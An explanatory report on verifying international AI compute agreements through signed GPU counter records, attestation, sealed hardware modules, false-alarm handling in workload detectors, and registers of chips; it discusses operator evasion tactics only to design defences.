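A tap on a network cable copies or counts the traffic that passes, so a verifier can compare its own figures with the reported link bytes. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tapping the links between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, would be very difficult. Tapping the links between servers is easier but shows less. The same report suggests that taps that can also send data could be used to check that most of a cluster's memory holds particular contents, such as random data or known weights. This would extend the idea of the residency test to a whole cluster.

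*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the data centre's boundary that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The device would not see gradients that GPUs exchange inside the building.

Traffic between servers is only moderate evidence of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that traffic patterns within a server or a group of servers would distinguish training from inference, because large inference jobs also split a model across chips. Training and inference can also send similar amounts of data. To average the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each copy of the model sends about 140 GB. An inference service that runs prefill and decode on separate servers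 sends the KV cache between them, and with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this would reach 140 GB after about 430,000 prompt tokens.

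## What hardware-rooted collection would require

No instrument outside an accelerator can measure how long its tensor cores were busy, so a verifier who wants that figure has to get it from the chip in a form the operator cannot alter. NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips already sign attestation reports. These reports contain no counter readings, but much of the system that produces them would be useful for signing such readings.

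### What NVIDIA's chips can sign today

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, only the Secure Processor, a small security controller on the H100, can read it. The chip signs its attestation reports with another key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and hashes of some of its firmware. If that firmware changes, so does the key. The fused key signs a certificate for the derived one, so a verifier can check that the signing key matches the reported firmware.

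Secure boot checks the firmware only when the chip starts. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that once the firmware loads, the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. A verifier who checks the firmware once therefore knows what firmware the chip will run until it restarts, unless someone has found a flaw in these protections.

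To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip includes in its signed reply. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty results of checking the report, including the chip's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matched, and whether secure boot and the debugging features were on. None is a count of the work the chip has done. The hashes do not cover work either, because NVIDIA lists the measured components as fixed hardware settings, firmware and the state of the hardware at initialization, none of which depends on what the chip computes later.

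### Counters in confidential mode

Confidential computing already provides encryption and attestation that signed usage readings could build on, but NVIDIA designed it to hide a customer's work from the machine's owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that an attacker could use performance counters to infer what the chip is doing, so NVIDIA disables them when confidential mode is fully on. They do not say whether this includes DCGM's tensor active field, but that field comes from hardware performance counters, so a verifier should expect to lose it.

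Confidential mode also limits the baseboard management controller to reading anonymous information about the card's health. A cloud company that used this separate computer to check its tenants' readings would lose most of that check.

A development mode called CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. It is little help to a verifier because a GPU started in this mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes for the H100's generation. NVIDIA's documentation is also inconsistent about whether profiling works in this mode. *Known Issues*, a list for Nsight Compute users, rules out profiling in any confidential-computing mode, whereas the white paper describes the development mode as intended for profiling. The two documents may cover different tools or software versions.

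Even if NVIDIA turned the counters on, confidential computing alone would not authenticate them for an outsider. When the driver starts, it and the GPU agree on shared secret keys, which they use to encrypt and authenticate messages to each other. This keeps the host from seeing a reading, or changing it undetected, on its way to the driver. But the driver holds the same keys, so it could invent a reading and authenticate it as if it came from the GPU. An operator that runs its own virtual machine controls that driver, so the verifier needs a signature from a key that never leaves the chip.

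The protected area is also small compared with a large training run. On H100-generation GPUs, NVIDIA's mode for eight-GPU servers leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes encryption on both NVLink and PCIe in the next generation, Blackwell, where one virtual machine can contain up to eight GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, concludes that confidential computing needs more research before regulators could depend on it, and that it is better suited to checking a single GPU than to attesting a whole frontier training run.

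### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing product to a remote monitoring system. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and now offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. A customer installs a software agent on each server, and it sends readings to a service that NVIDIA runs.

NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the readings the agent collects, which include most of those that matter for recognising training: tensor active (with separate figures by number type), DRAM active, PCIe and NVLink traffic, memory used, power, and energy since the driver last loaded. The agent also records each GPU's serial number and the time the machine last started. A regulator with genuine values for all of these would have more information than Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which uses nine readings.

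The service also checks the GPU's integrity. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the product, the agent requests attestation evidence signed by the chip and forwards it to an NVIDIA service, which compares it with the expected values. These checks run daily or on demand.

The signature covers the evidence about the chip's firmware and configuration. The usage readings come from DCGM and related software on the host, and NVIDIA's documentation doesn't describe the chip signing them. An operator could therefore pass the daily check and then send false tensor activity readings, for example by changing the agent, whose source code is public. The product doesn't need to prevent this, because its customers are monitoring their own machines and have no reason to falsify the readings.

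Fleet Intelligence shows that attestation and working counters can coexist. Its attestation runs on systems outside confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, so the ban on counters in that mode does not apply. But the attestation works only on Blackwell and newer chips. Chips of the H100's generation can use the service without attestation, so it gives a verifier no signed evidence about a very large number of existing chips.

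NVIDIA presents the service as optional. In its December announcement, the company said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Some customers would probably see mandatory signed readings as tracking.

### Protecting the path from counter to signature

Code on the chip has to read the registers and sign the values before the host and driver handle them. An operator could then withhold a record but not alter it.

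O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe such a scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The chip has meters for clock cycles or other activity, a protected environment that collects the measurements, and a security module that signs them. They stress that designers have to protect the connections between these parts as well as the parts themselves. Even a perfectly secure signing module would sign a false value that reached it from a compromised meter.

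The H100 has some of the required hardware: one processor that manages the chip's resources and another that holds its identity key. Gu and colleagues found that the precise functions of these processors are largely undocumented, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much work it would take to connect them to the counters.

The verifier also needs to know which event each counter records, because the driver can change this for some counters. An operator could set one of these to count a rarer event and get a valid signature on a low number. To prevent this, the chip needs either counters that always record the same event or a signed copy of the settings. Dedicated counters would also let engineers run profilers without creating gaps in the verifier's record.

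### Totals and resets

The signed values should be running totals rather than percentages, so that if a record is discarded, any later record that arrives still includes the work it covered. The operator can then hide work only by resetting the total or by suppressing every later record.

The simplest protection against resets would be to keep the totals in memory that holds its contents without power, such as flash. But a typical flash block tolerates about 100,000 rewrites, so saving the totals every ten seconds would wear one out in under 12 days unless the chip spread the writes over many blocks. A design that normally needs fewer writes keeps the totals in ordinary registers and saves only a boot count, which rises by one at each start and can never go down. An operator who restarted a chip just before each ten-second record would raise the boot count by 8,640 a day.

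The boot count shows that work may be missing but not how much. The chip could save its final totals during an orderly shutdown, but not during a sudden loss of power. Frequent records limit how much work can be missing. If a verifier has a record from ten seconds before a power cut, at most ten seconds of work is unaccounted for.

The registers also need to be wide enough. A 32-bit register counting cycles at 1.98 GHz, the H100's top speed, returns to zero every 2.2 seconds, while a 64-bit register would take almost 300 years to do so.

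### Nonces and stolen keys

A signature alone does not stop an operator from replaying an old record. The nonce prevents this, because the chip could not have included that number before the verifier chose it. The verifier also has to note when the record arrives, because the chip must have signed it after the verifier chose the nonce and before the record arrived.

The protection has to cover requests for readings as well as the values returned. Gu and colleagues examined the encrypted messages between the driver and the H100 and found that most of the message queue information was readable. They warn that an attacker on the host could change some of it and so reorder, repeat or omit calls. A host might therefore be able to drop a request for a reading even if it could not change the reading. If every request carried a nonce, a missing reply would be obvious and an old reply could not be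 reused.

Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so a verifier might not be able to send a nonce every few seconds. The chip could instead include in each record a hash of the previous one, forming a chain. One nonce a day would then prove that the records following it were new, though the verifier would take longer to learn of a problem.

None of this helps if the operator can copy a chip's private key, since it could then sign any record on an ordinary computer. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same problem for methods of locating chips, where an owner could move the key to a chip in another country. Each chip has its own key, so an operator relying on physical attacks would have to extract 1,000 keys to hide a training run on 1,000 chips. A software flaw that exposed the keys remotely would be much more serious, because one method might work on every chip.

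### The code that reads the counters

A genuine chip can sign false values if the code that reads its counters falsifies them, so the verifier needs proof of which code ran. A signature from NVIDIA's derived key provides part of that proof, because it also identifies the firmware used to derive the key. But Gu and colleagues describe the inputs only as "specific firmware measurements", which may not include the code that would read the counters. Adding a hash of that code to the record would prove which code read them.

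The verifier also has to know what the approved code does. Monfared and colleagues point out that a trusted host can issue nonces and log replies correctly while the GPU remains opaque. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so the United States and China would each have to inspect it or trust NVIDIA's account of it. A small program that only reads and signs counters would be easier to inspect than the firmware that manages the entire chip.

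If researchers find a flaw in approved firmware, an operator could reinstall the flawed version, which still carries a valid signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the usual defence, rollback protection, in which the chip refuses any firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in its secure memory.

### Missing chips

An operator can also leave chips out of its records, which O'Gara and colleagues call selective reporting. They suggest checking which chips are connected to one another. Each chip could require proof of identity from any chip it exchanges data with. The verifier would then learn of an undeclared chip as soon as it exchanged data with a declared one.

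NVIDIA's hardware has some of the necessary parts. The latest GPU attestation format can include identifiers for the connections between a GPU and the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the company's recent network cards and sixth-generation NVLink switch can attest their own firmware. A verifier might use these features to compare a cluster's declared layout with the one the hardware reports.

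This would not catch a separate cluster made entirely of undeclared chips. O'Gara and colleagues also describe how an operator could link two supposedly separate clusters. Each cluster would train a copy of the model and average its gradients internally, and a few compromised devices would send the averages between the clusters. Much less data would move between the clusters than inside them, and the operator would have to tamper with only those few devices.

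### A signed record

The following illustrative sketch combines these requirements in a 256-byte record. No current chip produces such a record. The sizes assume a widely used type of 96-byte signature.

| Field | Bytes | What the verifier can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | 16 | Which chip signed |
| Boot count | 8 | Whether the totals have restarted |
| Firmware hash | 48 | Whether approved code read the counters |
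| Elapsed cycles | 8 | How long the chip has run since it started |
| Tensor-active cycles | 8 | The upper bound on tensor-core arithmetic |
| Device-memory bytes read | 8 | Whether arithmetic or memory traffic dominated |
| Device-memory bytes written | 8 | Whether there were large writes, as in optimizer updates |
| NVLink and PCIe bytes, sent and received | 32 | Whether the totals match those of the chips at the other end |
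| Energy | 8 | Whether an outside power meter agrees |
| Nonce | 16 | Whether the record is new |
| Signature | 96 | Whether anyone has changed the record |

Suppose a network fault stops all records between noon on Monday and noon on Tuesday. The boot count is 41 both before and after the gap. Elapsed cycles have risen by 151 trillion, which is a day at 1.75 GHz, and tensor-active cycles by 76 trillion. The tensor cores were therefore busy for about half the day, and on an H100 they performed at most about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations at 16 bits. If Tuesday's boot count were 43, the chip would have restarted twice during the gap, and the verifier could not calculate how much work it did before the second restart.

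The amount of data is modest. At one record every 10 seconds, each chip produces 8,640 records a day, or 2.2 MB. For 100,000 chips, this comes to about 221 GB a day, or an average of 20 megabits a second. The verifier would have to check 10,000 signatures a second. If one processor core can check 1,000 a second, ten cores would be enough.

Ten-second totals are enough for estimating compute, but they blur the pattern of training steps. Rahman and Tajdari's detector, for example, uses readings taken every second. The chip could collect totals every second and sign ten sets together, so it would still make only one signature every 10 seconds. Each extra set adds 72 bytes, which would increase the record to 904 bytes and the daily data volume to about 781 GB.

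The sketch does not divide tensor activity by number type. Doing so would tighten the upper bound on compute and add 8 bytes per type. The separate totals for memory reads and writes may be harder to provide, because DCGM offers no running total for device memory.

A simpler record might be enough for some purposes. O'Gara and colleagues cite Petrie's argument that clock cycles are the best single quantity to meter because they are easy to track, hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the arithmetic in training. A verifier with only elapsed cycles would have to assume that the tensor cores were always busy. For the chip in the example, that assumption would double the upper bound. The record would also not show whether the work was training or inference.

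Operators may object that any of these records could reveal secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks about a company's training methods could speed up its competitors, and that even fear of leaks could make developers race harder. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s and which had a built-in way to access phone calls. Opposition over privacy and security kept it from wide use. A ten-second total reveals much less than a profiler's kernel-by-kernel counts, but months of totals could still show when a company trains and on what scale.

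### Three ways to build it

| Route | Readiness | Main cost | Main physical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update on existing chips | Fastest, if the maker cooperates | Engineering and security testing by the maker | Depends on protections that the chip already has |
| Sealed module beside the chip (flexHEG) | Still a concept in mid-2025 | Extra hardware, cooling and maintenance for every chip | An attacker may separate the module from the chip |
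| New silicon | Roughly 4 to 8 years after the maker starts | Redesigning each accelerator | An attacker needs to alter the chip itself or extract its key |

A firmware update would not require manufacturing new hardware. *Technical Options* treats firmware as stronger than ordinary software, because secure boot rejects unsigned code, and quicker to deploy than new hardware. The manufacturer would have to sign the update, so neither an operator nor a regulator could produce it alone. The update could also only add functions that the existing hardware supports. For example, keeping a boot count would depend on the chip's secure storage.

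The protections on existing chips may not be strong enough to stop an owner who wants to defeat them. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers designed components such as protected environments and secure memory for other purposes, and recommend testing them again against such an owner. In a voltage-glitching attack, for example, someone replaces the firmware and briefly disturbs the power supply while the chip checks the new firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes.

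The derived key would be a second obstacle to this attack, because the altered firmware should produce a different key unless the attacker also disturbed the measurement. The attack would presumably have to succeed again at every restart, which is feasible for a few chips in a laboratory but much harder to do across a data centre without leaving traces.

### The sealed module

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sets out the best-known proposal for new hardware, usually called flexHEG. It places the accelerator inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to pass on data that breaks a limit. Ideally, its design would be open source so that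 rival states could each examine it.

The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's link traffic directly, so its link measurements don't depend on the accelerator's own reports. It can't monitor the tensor cores this way. If it sat outside the accelerator's package, it would have to get the tensor-active total from the accelerator before signing it, and a false value from the accelerator's firmware would then get a valid signature. To check the total, the processor would have to work out the amount of computation from the data and instructions that pass through it. This is easier when training uses many accelerators, because they have to exchange data through the processor. *Technical Options* includes a scheme for counting FLOP in this way.

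Engineers could add some versions of hardware-rooted collection to existing machines. *Technical Options* suggests replacing the network card or the server's management controller, or using a spare PCIe slot. A device in a PCIe slot might read the accelerator's device memory directly, but a sophisticated operator could interfere with the reads on the way, and NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such reads. A network card would have access to the traffic between servers but not to the data that GPUs inside one server exchange over NVLink.

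Fitting the module after manufacture gives an attacker more opportunities to separate it from the accelerator. The enclosure is meant to prevent this, and O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to build one. A mesh of fine wires could detect drilling, or a small radio could detect changes in how its signal reflects inside the box. Another design derives the chip's secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so opening the enclosure destroys the key even when the power is off. Most research on such protection has dealt with smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure also has to let the heat out.

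False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a site with 100,000 of them would have about 27 a day. If every alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $300 million a year. *Technical Options* argues that checking past use requires only an enclosure that shows when someone has tampered with it, and that disabling the chip becomes necessary only when the hardware has to guarantee future behaviour. A verifier who only wants untampered counter records could therefore accept a simpler and cheaper enclosure.

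*Technical Options* gives no price for the module but roughly guesses that developers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. For a $30,000 chip alone, these increases come to $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. A $600 budget looks tight for a processor, an enclosure and changes to cooling, while $6,000 leaves much more room.

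The same report's target was large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the hardware could go into the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described flexHEGs as conceptual. The 2027 target therefore looks very hard to meet for sealed enclosures. A modified network card could plausibly come sooner, since NVIDIA's current cards can already attest their firmware.

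### New silicon

Building the monitor into the accelerator gives the best access to the counters and the strongest protection against tampering. The registers, the signing logic and the wires between them would be inside one chip, where an attacker would need expensive equipment to alter a signal. O'Gara and colleagues say such equipment is becoming cheaper, including electron microscopes for studying a chip's design and focused ion beams for changing its circuits.

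*Technical Options* also notes that the complexity of modern chips makes it harder for an attacker to find the right wire and harder for an inspector to find a flaw the maker put there deliberately. It therefore proposes keeping the monitoring functions in separate blocks whose design the maker could publish.

The delay is the main disadvantage. *Technical Options* estimates it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips were no longer useful for frontier development. If a maker started in December 2026, the change would be complete between about August 2030 and late 2034. The estimate assumes the total computing power of installed chips keeps growing at its recent pace. Slower growth would leave older chips in use longer.

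Even then, older chips would remain, and a treaty with a low limit would have to cover them, since a large cluster of H100s can reach the draft treaty's limit within days. A treaty like that would therefore need some method for existing chips as well as new ones, which is one reason O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofits especially valuable.

Built-in monitoring would also need the cooperation of every company that designs accelerators, including, for Chinese chips, Huawei and its competitors. O'Gara and colleagues point to a growing number of companies designing their own, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. A standard external module could serve several of these designs.

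## Using counter records under a treaty

Even if every declared chip signs its counter totals and nobody can alter or replay them, the states in the treaty still have to decide what to do when a chip's record looks like training.

### False alarms across a fleet

Rahman and Tajdari's detector classified about 98% of its test windows correctly, but it flagged 3.06% of the 30-second windows in which no training took place. At that rate, 100,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 3,060 flags in every window, or 3,060 chip-days of flagged time per day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 23,400 chip-days on H100s running at half their peak 16-bit speed. Within eight days, a compliant operator's records would therefore contain as much apparent training as a prohibited run.

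Waiting for more evidence helps if the errors are independent. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three of five consecutive windows. With independent errors at a rate of 3.06%, that rule would raise alarms on about 27 of the 100,000 chips over any five windows.

However, the detector probably misjudges the same programs each time. The 3.06% rate comes from fewer than 60 distinct programs. If they all ran for the same length of time, two that the detector always misjudged would produce a rate above 3%. The detector would then flag the same 3,060 chips all day, and waiting would not clear them. A detector like the one that misjudged all of Kimpson's prefill could flag nearly every chip in a service that ran little besides prefill.

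Repeated false alarms are at least easier to explain. If thousands of chips raise an alarm because they run the same prefill software, the verifier can examine that software once and add recordings of it to the detector's examples of permitted work. The recordings need to cover several days. When Kimpson used about four minutes of one decode run as the examples, his detector flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the decode he recorded on other days.

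Teaching a detector to accept a permitted program that causes false alarms can make it easier for a cheater to hide training. Such a program already resembles training, so the detector may then accept similar training too. The verifier would have to retest the detector with hidden training designed to look like that program.

The other remedy is to pool flags across chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 23 days, so a verifier enforcing that limit could ignore isolated flags and look for large groups of chips that exchange data and stay flagged for days. Pooling works less well for the draft's approval threshold of 10²² operations, which ten H100s could reach in the same 23 days. A group of ten flagged chips would be hard to pick out among 3,060.

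### From an alarm to an inspection

Many alarms would be false, so a treaty should treat them as nuclear inspectors treat anomalies, as grounds for inquiry rather than proof of a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from least to most demanding. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to a group of flagged chips.

| Response | What it could mean for flagged chips |
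|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator says which job was running |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors take faster readings or profile the job's kernels |
| More intrusive checks | People examine the code, starting with the operator's own staff |
| Precautionary pause | The operator switches the chips off until the inquiry ends |
| Partial penalty | The other states impose a limited sanction |

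The partial penalty is meant to deter an operator from building one large violation out of many ambiguous incidents. Most alarms should end at the first stage, where arms control studies have found standing commissions of experts from both sides helpful.

A verifier could also abuse this system to study a rival's software. Every alarm gives it a reason to ask for more access, so it would benefit from a detector that raised many alarms. The states would therefore have to agree on the alarm threshold in advance, and perhaps on a maximum number of intrusive inspections a year.

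### Secret or open detectors

In Rahman and Tajdari's "disaster scenario," an evader uses a stolen detector to try to hide training. One tactic was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training took up 40% of the ten seconds but less than half of either window. Another was to run a copy of the detector during training and switch to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability of training reached 0.30.

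A national regulator might be able to keep its detector secret from the companies it oversees, at least for a while. Rival states probably could not keep a detector secret from each other, if the online reply to the paper is right that each would insist on inspecting it. A state trying to evade detection would then receive the detector under the treaty, and the verifier would have to plan for the lower detection rates against evaders who know how it works.

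Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make a similar argument about overseeing chip production. They expect the main attackers to be the participating states, which will know how the system works anyway, so they argue that publishing its details mostly helps independent experts find flaws.

The online reply proposes publishing the measurements and the algorithm while keeping the sampling times secret and changing them often. Secret times should work against the boundary tactic, because if the evader doesn't know when the five-second windows start, four seconds of continuous training will fill more than half of some window in four cases out of five. They do much less against the copied detector, because an evader can run the copy on every possible window and train only when it flags none of them.

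Neither state would trust the other to choose which time windows the verifier examines, but a standard cryptographic method solves this problem. Each state picks a random number and publishes a hash of it, which commits the state to the number without revealing it. Once the chips have signed their records, both states reveal their numbers. The two numbers together determine which chips and time windows the verifier examines, so neither state can predict the selection in advance.

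Baker and colleagues suggest that experts could vet some methods publicly while verifiers keep others confidential, so that an evader also has to worry about unknown methods. For example, each state might run a private detector on the same signed records. Its result could justify a request for clarification, but would only weakly support an accusation because the other state could not check it.

The states should also keep old records so that they can recheck them with later detectors, which could recognise disguises that this year's detector misses. Rahman and Tajdari's detector recognised every disguise once it had trained on examples. Late detection might still deter an operator, although the operator would already have its model.

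### Who holds the keys

Signed records are weak evidence for a government that distrusts the chips' maker. The maker could approve firmware that falsifies records, or keep copies of the chips' signing keys and forge records for any chip.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the states might revoke the maker's authority to approve firmware and give it to a verifier they have chosen. The two sides could also work out the expected firmware hashes together by running an approved start-up sequence in a protected environment, instead of relying on the maker's published values. Or a chip could accept new firmware only if both sides have signed it. Neither side could then install dishonest firmware alone, but either could block an urgent security fix.

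Aarne and Petrie consider putting two security processors in each device, one built by each bloc to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They estimate that duplication might raise the extra cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude. But for counter records, both processors would have to read the same registers on the accelerator. If the accelerator's maker designed a register to undercount, both processors would report the same false total.

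Inspectors would therefore have to examine the accelerators as well. Aarne and Petrie propose intensive tests on a random sample of finished security devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and the same arithmetic applies to accelerators. If a maker has compromised 1,000 chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance is nearly 100% for 10,000 compromised chips and about 10% for 100. Inspectors would still have to recognise the flaw in a sampled chip.

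### What the records reveal

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the detector has no access to a model's weights, training data or the settings the developer chose. They expect this to reduce legal and commercial objections to monitoring. A competitor could still learn useful information from counter records. Suppose the totals show a training step every ten seconds, with each copy of the model sending 140 GB per step. If the developer is averaging gradients in the simplest way at 16 bits, the model has about 70 billion parameters. Months of records would also show how often runs stopped and how much demand the company's services had.

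Military users have further reasons for secrecy. Baker and colleagues note that an adversary could use declared chip locations to choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they shared the locations of their nuclear bases. Scher and colleagues suggest less invasive monitoring for sensitive clusters. They expect this to make a treaty easier to accept, but warn that states might support it less if they saw the different treatment as unfair.

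The verifier may not need to see the records. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", computers that both sides guard. The verifier supplies the machines and makes sure they run the agreed software, while the operator controls what leaves the building. Signed records from 100,000 chips would add about 9 GB to such a cluster each hour, while the results leaving it, one pass or fail per chip, would total 12.5 KB. Old records could stay inside for later detectors to analyse. A state could also submit a private detector, and the operator could check that it returned only a pass or fail without learning how it worked.

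### Chips outside the register

Counter records would come only from chips that states have declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. It cites estimates by Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner.

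Smaller hidden sites are much harder to find. Satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 could use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those 100 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 234 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

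*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for rogue data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by random inspections to check that registered owners still have their chips. They expect high coverage because relatively few companies hold most of the chips, but say it would be very hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

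Signed records would make such a register easier to maintain. If a registered chip stopped reporting, the operator would have to show whether it had failed or was in storage. If 5% of 100,000 chips failed each year, inspectors would have about 14 failures a day to check, and a trusted facility could destroy the broken chips to prevent secret repairs. This process would not detect chips that were never registered.

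### Counters among the six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully. Rahman and Tajdari present their work as evidence for the layer built into the chips.

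Baker and colleagues have a more ambitious plan for that layer, in which the chips would sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model or an answer. They treat classifying workloads from coarse measurements as a supplement to the six layers, because it cannot complete any of their four verification tasks.

| Task | What signed counter records could add |
|---|---|
| Check that declared work took place as described | Whether the time, arithmetic and traffic are plausible |
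| Check that declared models, data and code follow the rules | Almost nothing |
| Check that known data centres did no large undeclared work | A total to compare with the declared work |
| Check that there are no hidden data centres or clusters | Which registered chips have stopped reporting |

Counters are most useful for the third task. Suppose 100 H100s have been half busy for 30 days, so they could have performed at most about 1.3 × 10²³ operations at 16 bits. The operator declares its jobs, and the verifier reruns parts of them and finds that they account for 80% of that total. The remaining 20% is about 2.6 × 10²² operations, which is more than the draft treaty lets anyone use for training without approval. It could be padding, arithmetic repeated to save memory, or a hidden run. The verifier would need a tighter estimate of how efficiently the declared jobs ran. A power meter could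 test the counter total independently, but Kimpson and colleagues showed that this method also has a wide margin of error.

How much counters matter also depends on the rule. They would do little to enforce a requirement that developers test models for dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues say a rule against certain kinds of AI development is easier to verify, because it may be enough to know how much computation went into development and how much into other uses. Workload classification could provide this breakdown. The draft treaty's ban on large training runs is close to this kind of rule.

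Verification layers that rely on people could also protect the counters. To falsify signed records across a whole fleet, a state would probably need chip designers, firmware engineers and technicians, any of whom might reveal the deception. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection could weaken as AI systems take over engineering work.

### A public archive

Nobody has published the data needed to measure how often a detector raises false alarms in a large data centre. Under a 2026 online proposal, publicly funded computing centres would start publishing such data by releasing counter readings from their own AI jobs, each labelled with what the job was. The first readings would come from Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which contain GPUs of the H100's generation. Researchers use Alps to develop Apertus, a language model whose weights and training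 data are public.

According to the proposal, the leading AI companies probably won't label their large runs, and independent researchers can label their runs but lack the scale. A public project can do large runs and label them, and it has fewer secrets to protect. Other countries' centres could join later, and the archive could add power and network measurements.

Smaller collections, each covering a single GPU, already exist. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* came with a public set of its electrical current recordings, and Kimpson released 23.4 hours of his own. One day's readings from 10,000 GPUs would total 240,000 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much as Rahman and Tajdari collected. If all the chips spent that day on one training run, however, the readings would all come from a single program. Alps could show what training looks like across thousands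 of chips. Estimating a false-alarm rate would also require readings from busy commercial services, which a research centre doesn't run.

The proposal is based on Galmon, a network of volunteers who began monitoring Europe's Galileo navigation satellites after an outage in 2019, but it also explains where the comparison fails. Satellites broadcast their signals to everyone, and nobody was trying to deceive the volunteers. GPU readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them, and the operator can forge them. Participation would be voluntary, so the archive would mostly cover organisations that nobody suspects. An AI company might even join so that it could argue it needed no further verification. According to the proposal, the archive could not verify a treaty but would be a place to develop shared methods and standards.

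A public archive would also give evaders many examples of permitted work to imitate. That would matter a lot to a regulator relying on a secret detector, but much less to states that had already agreed to show each other their detectors.
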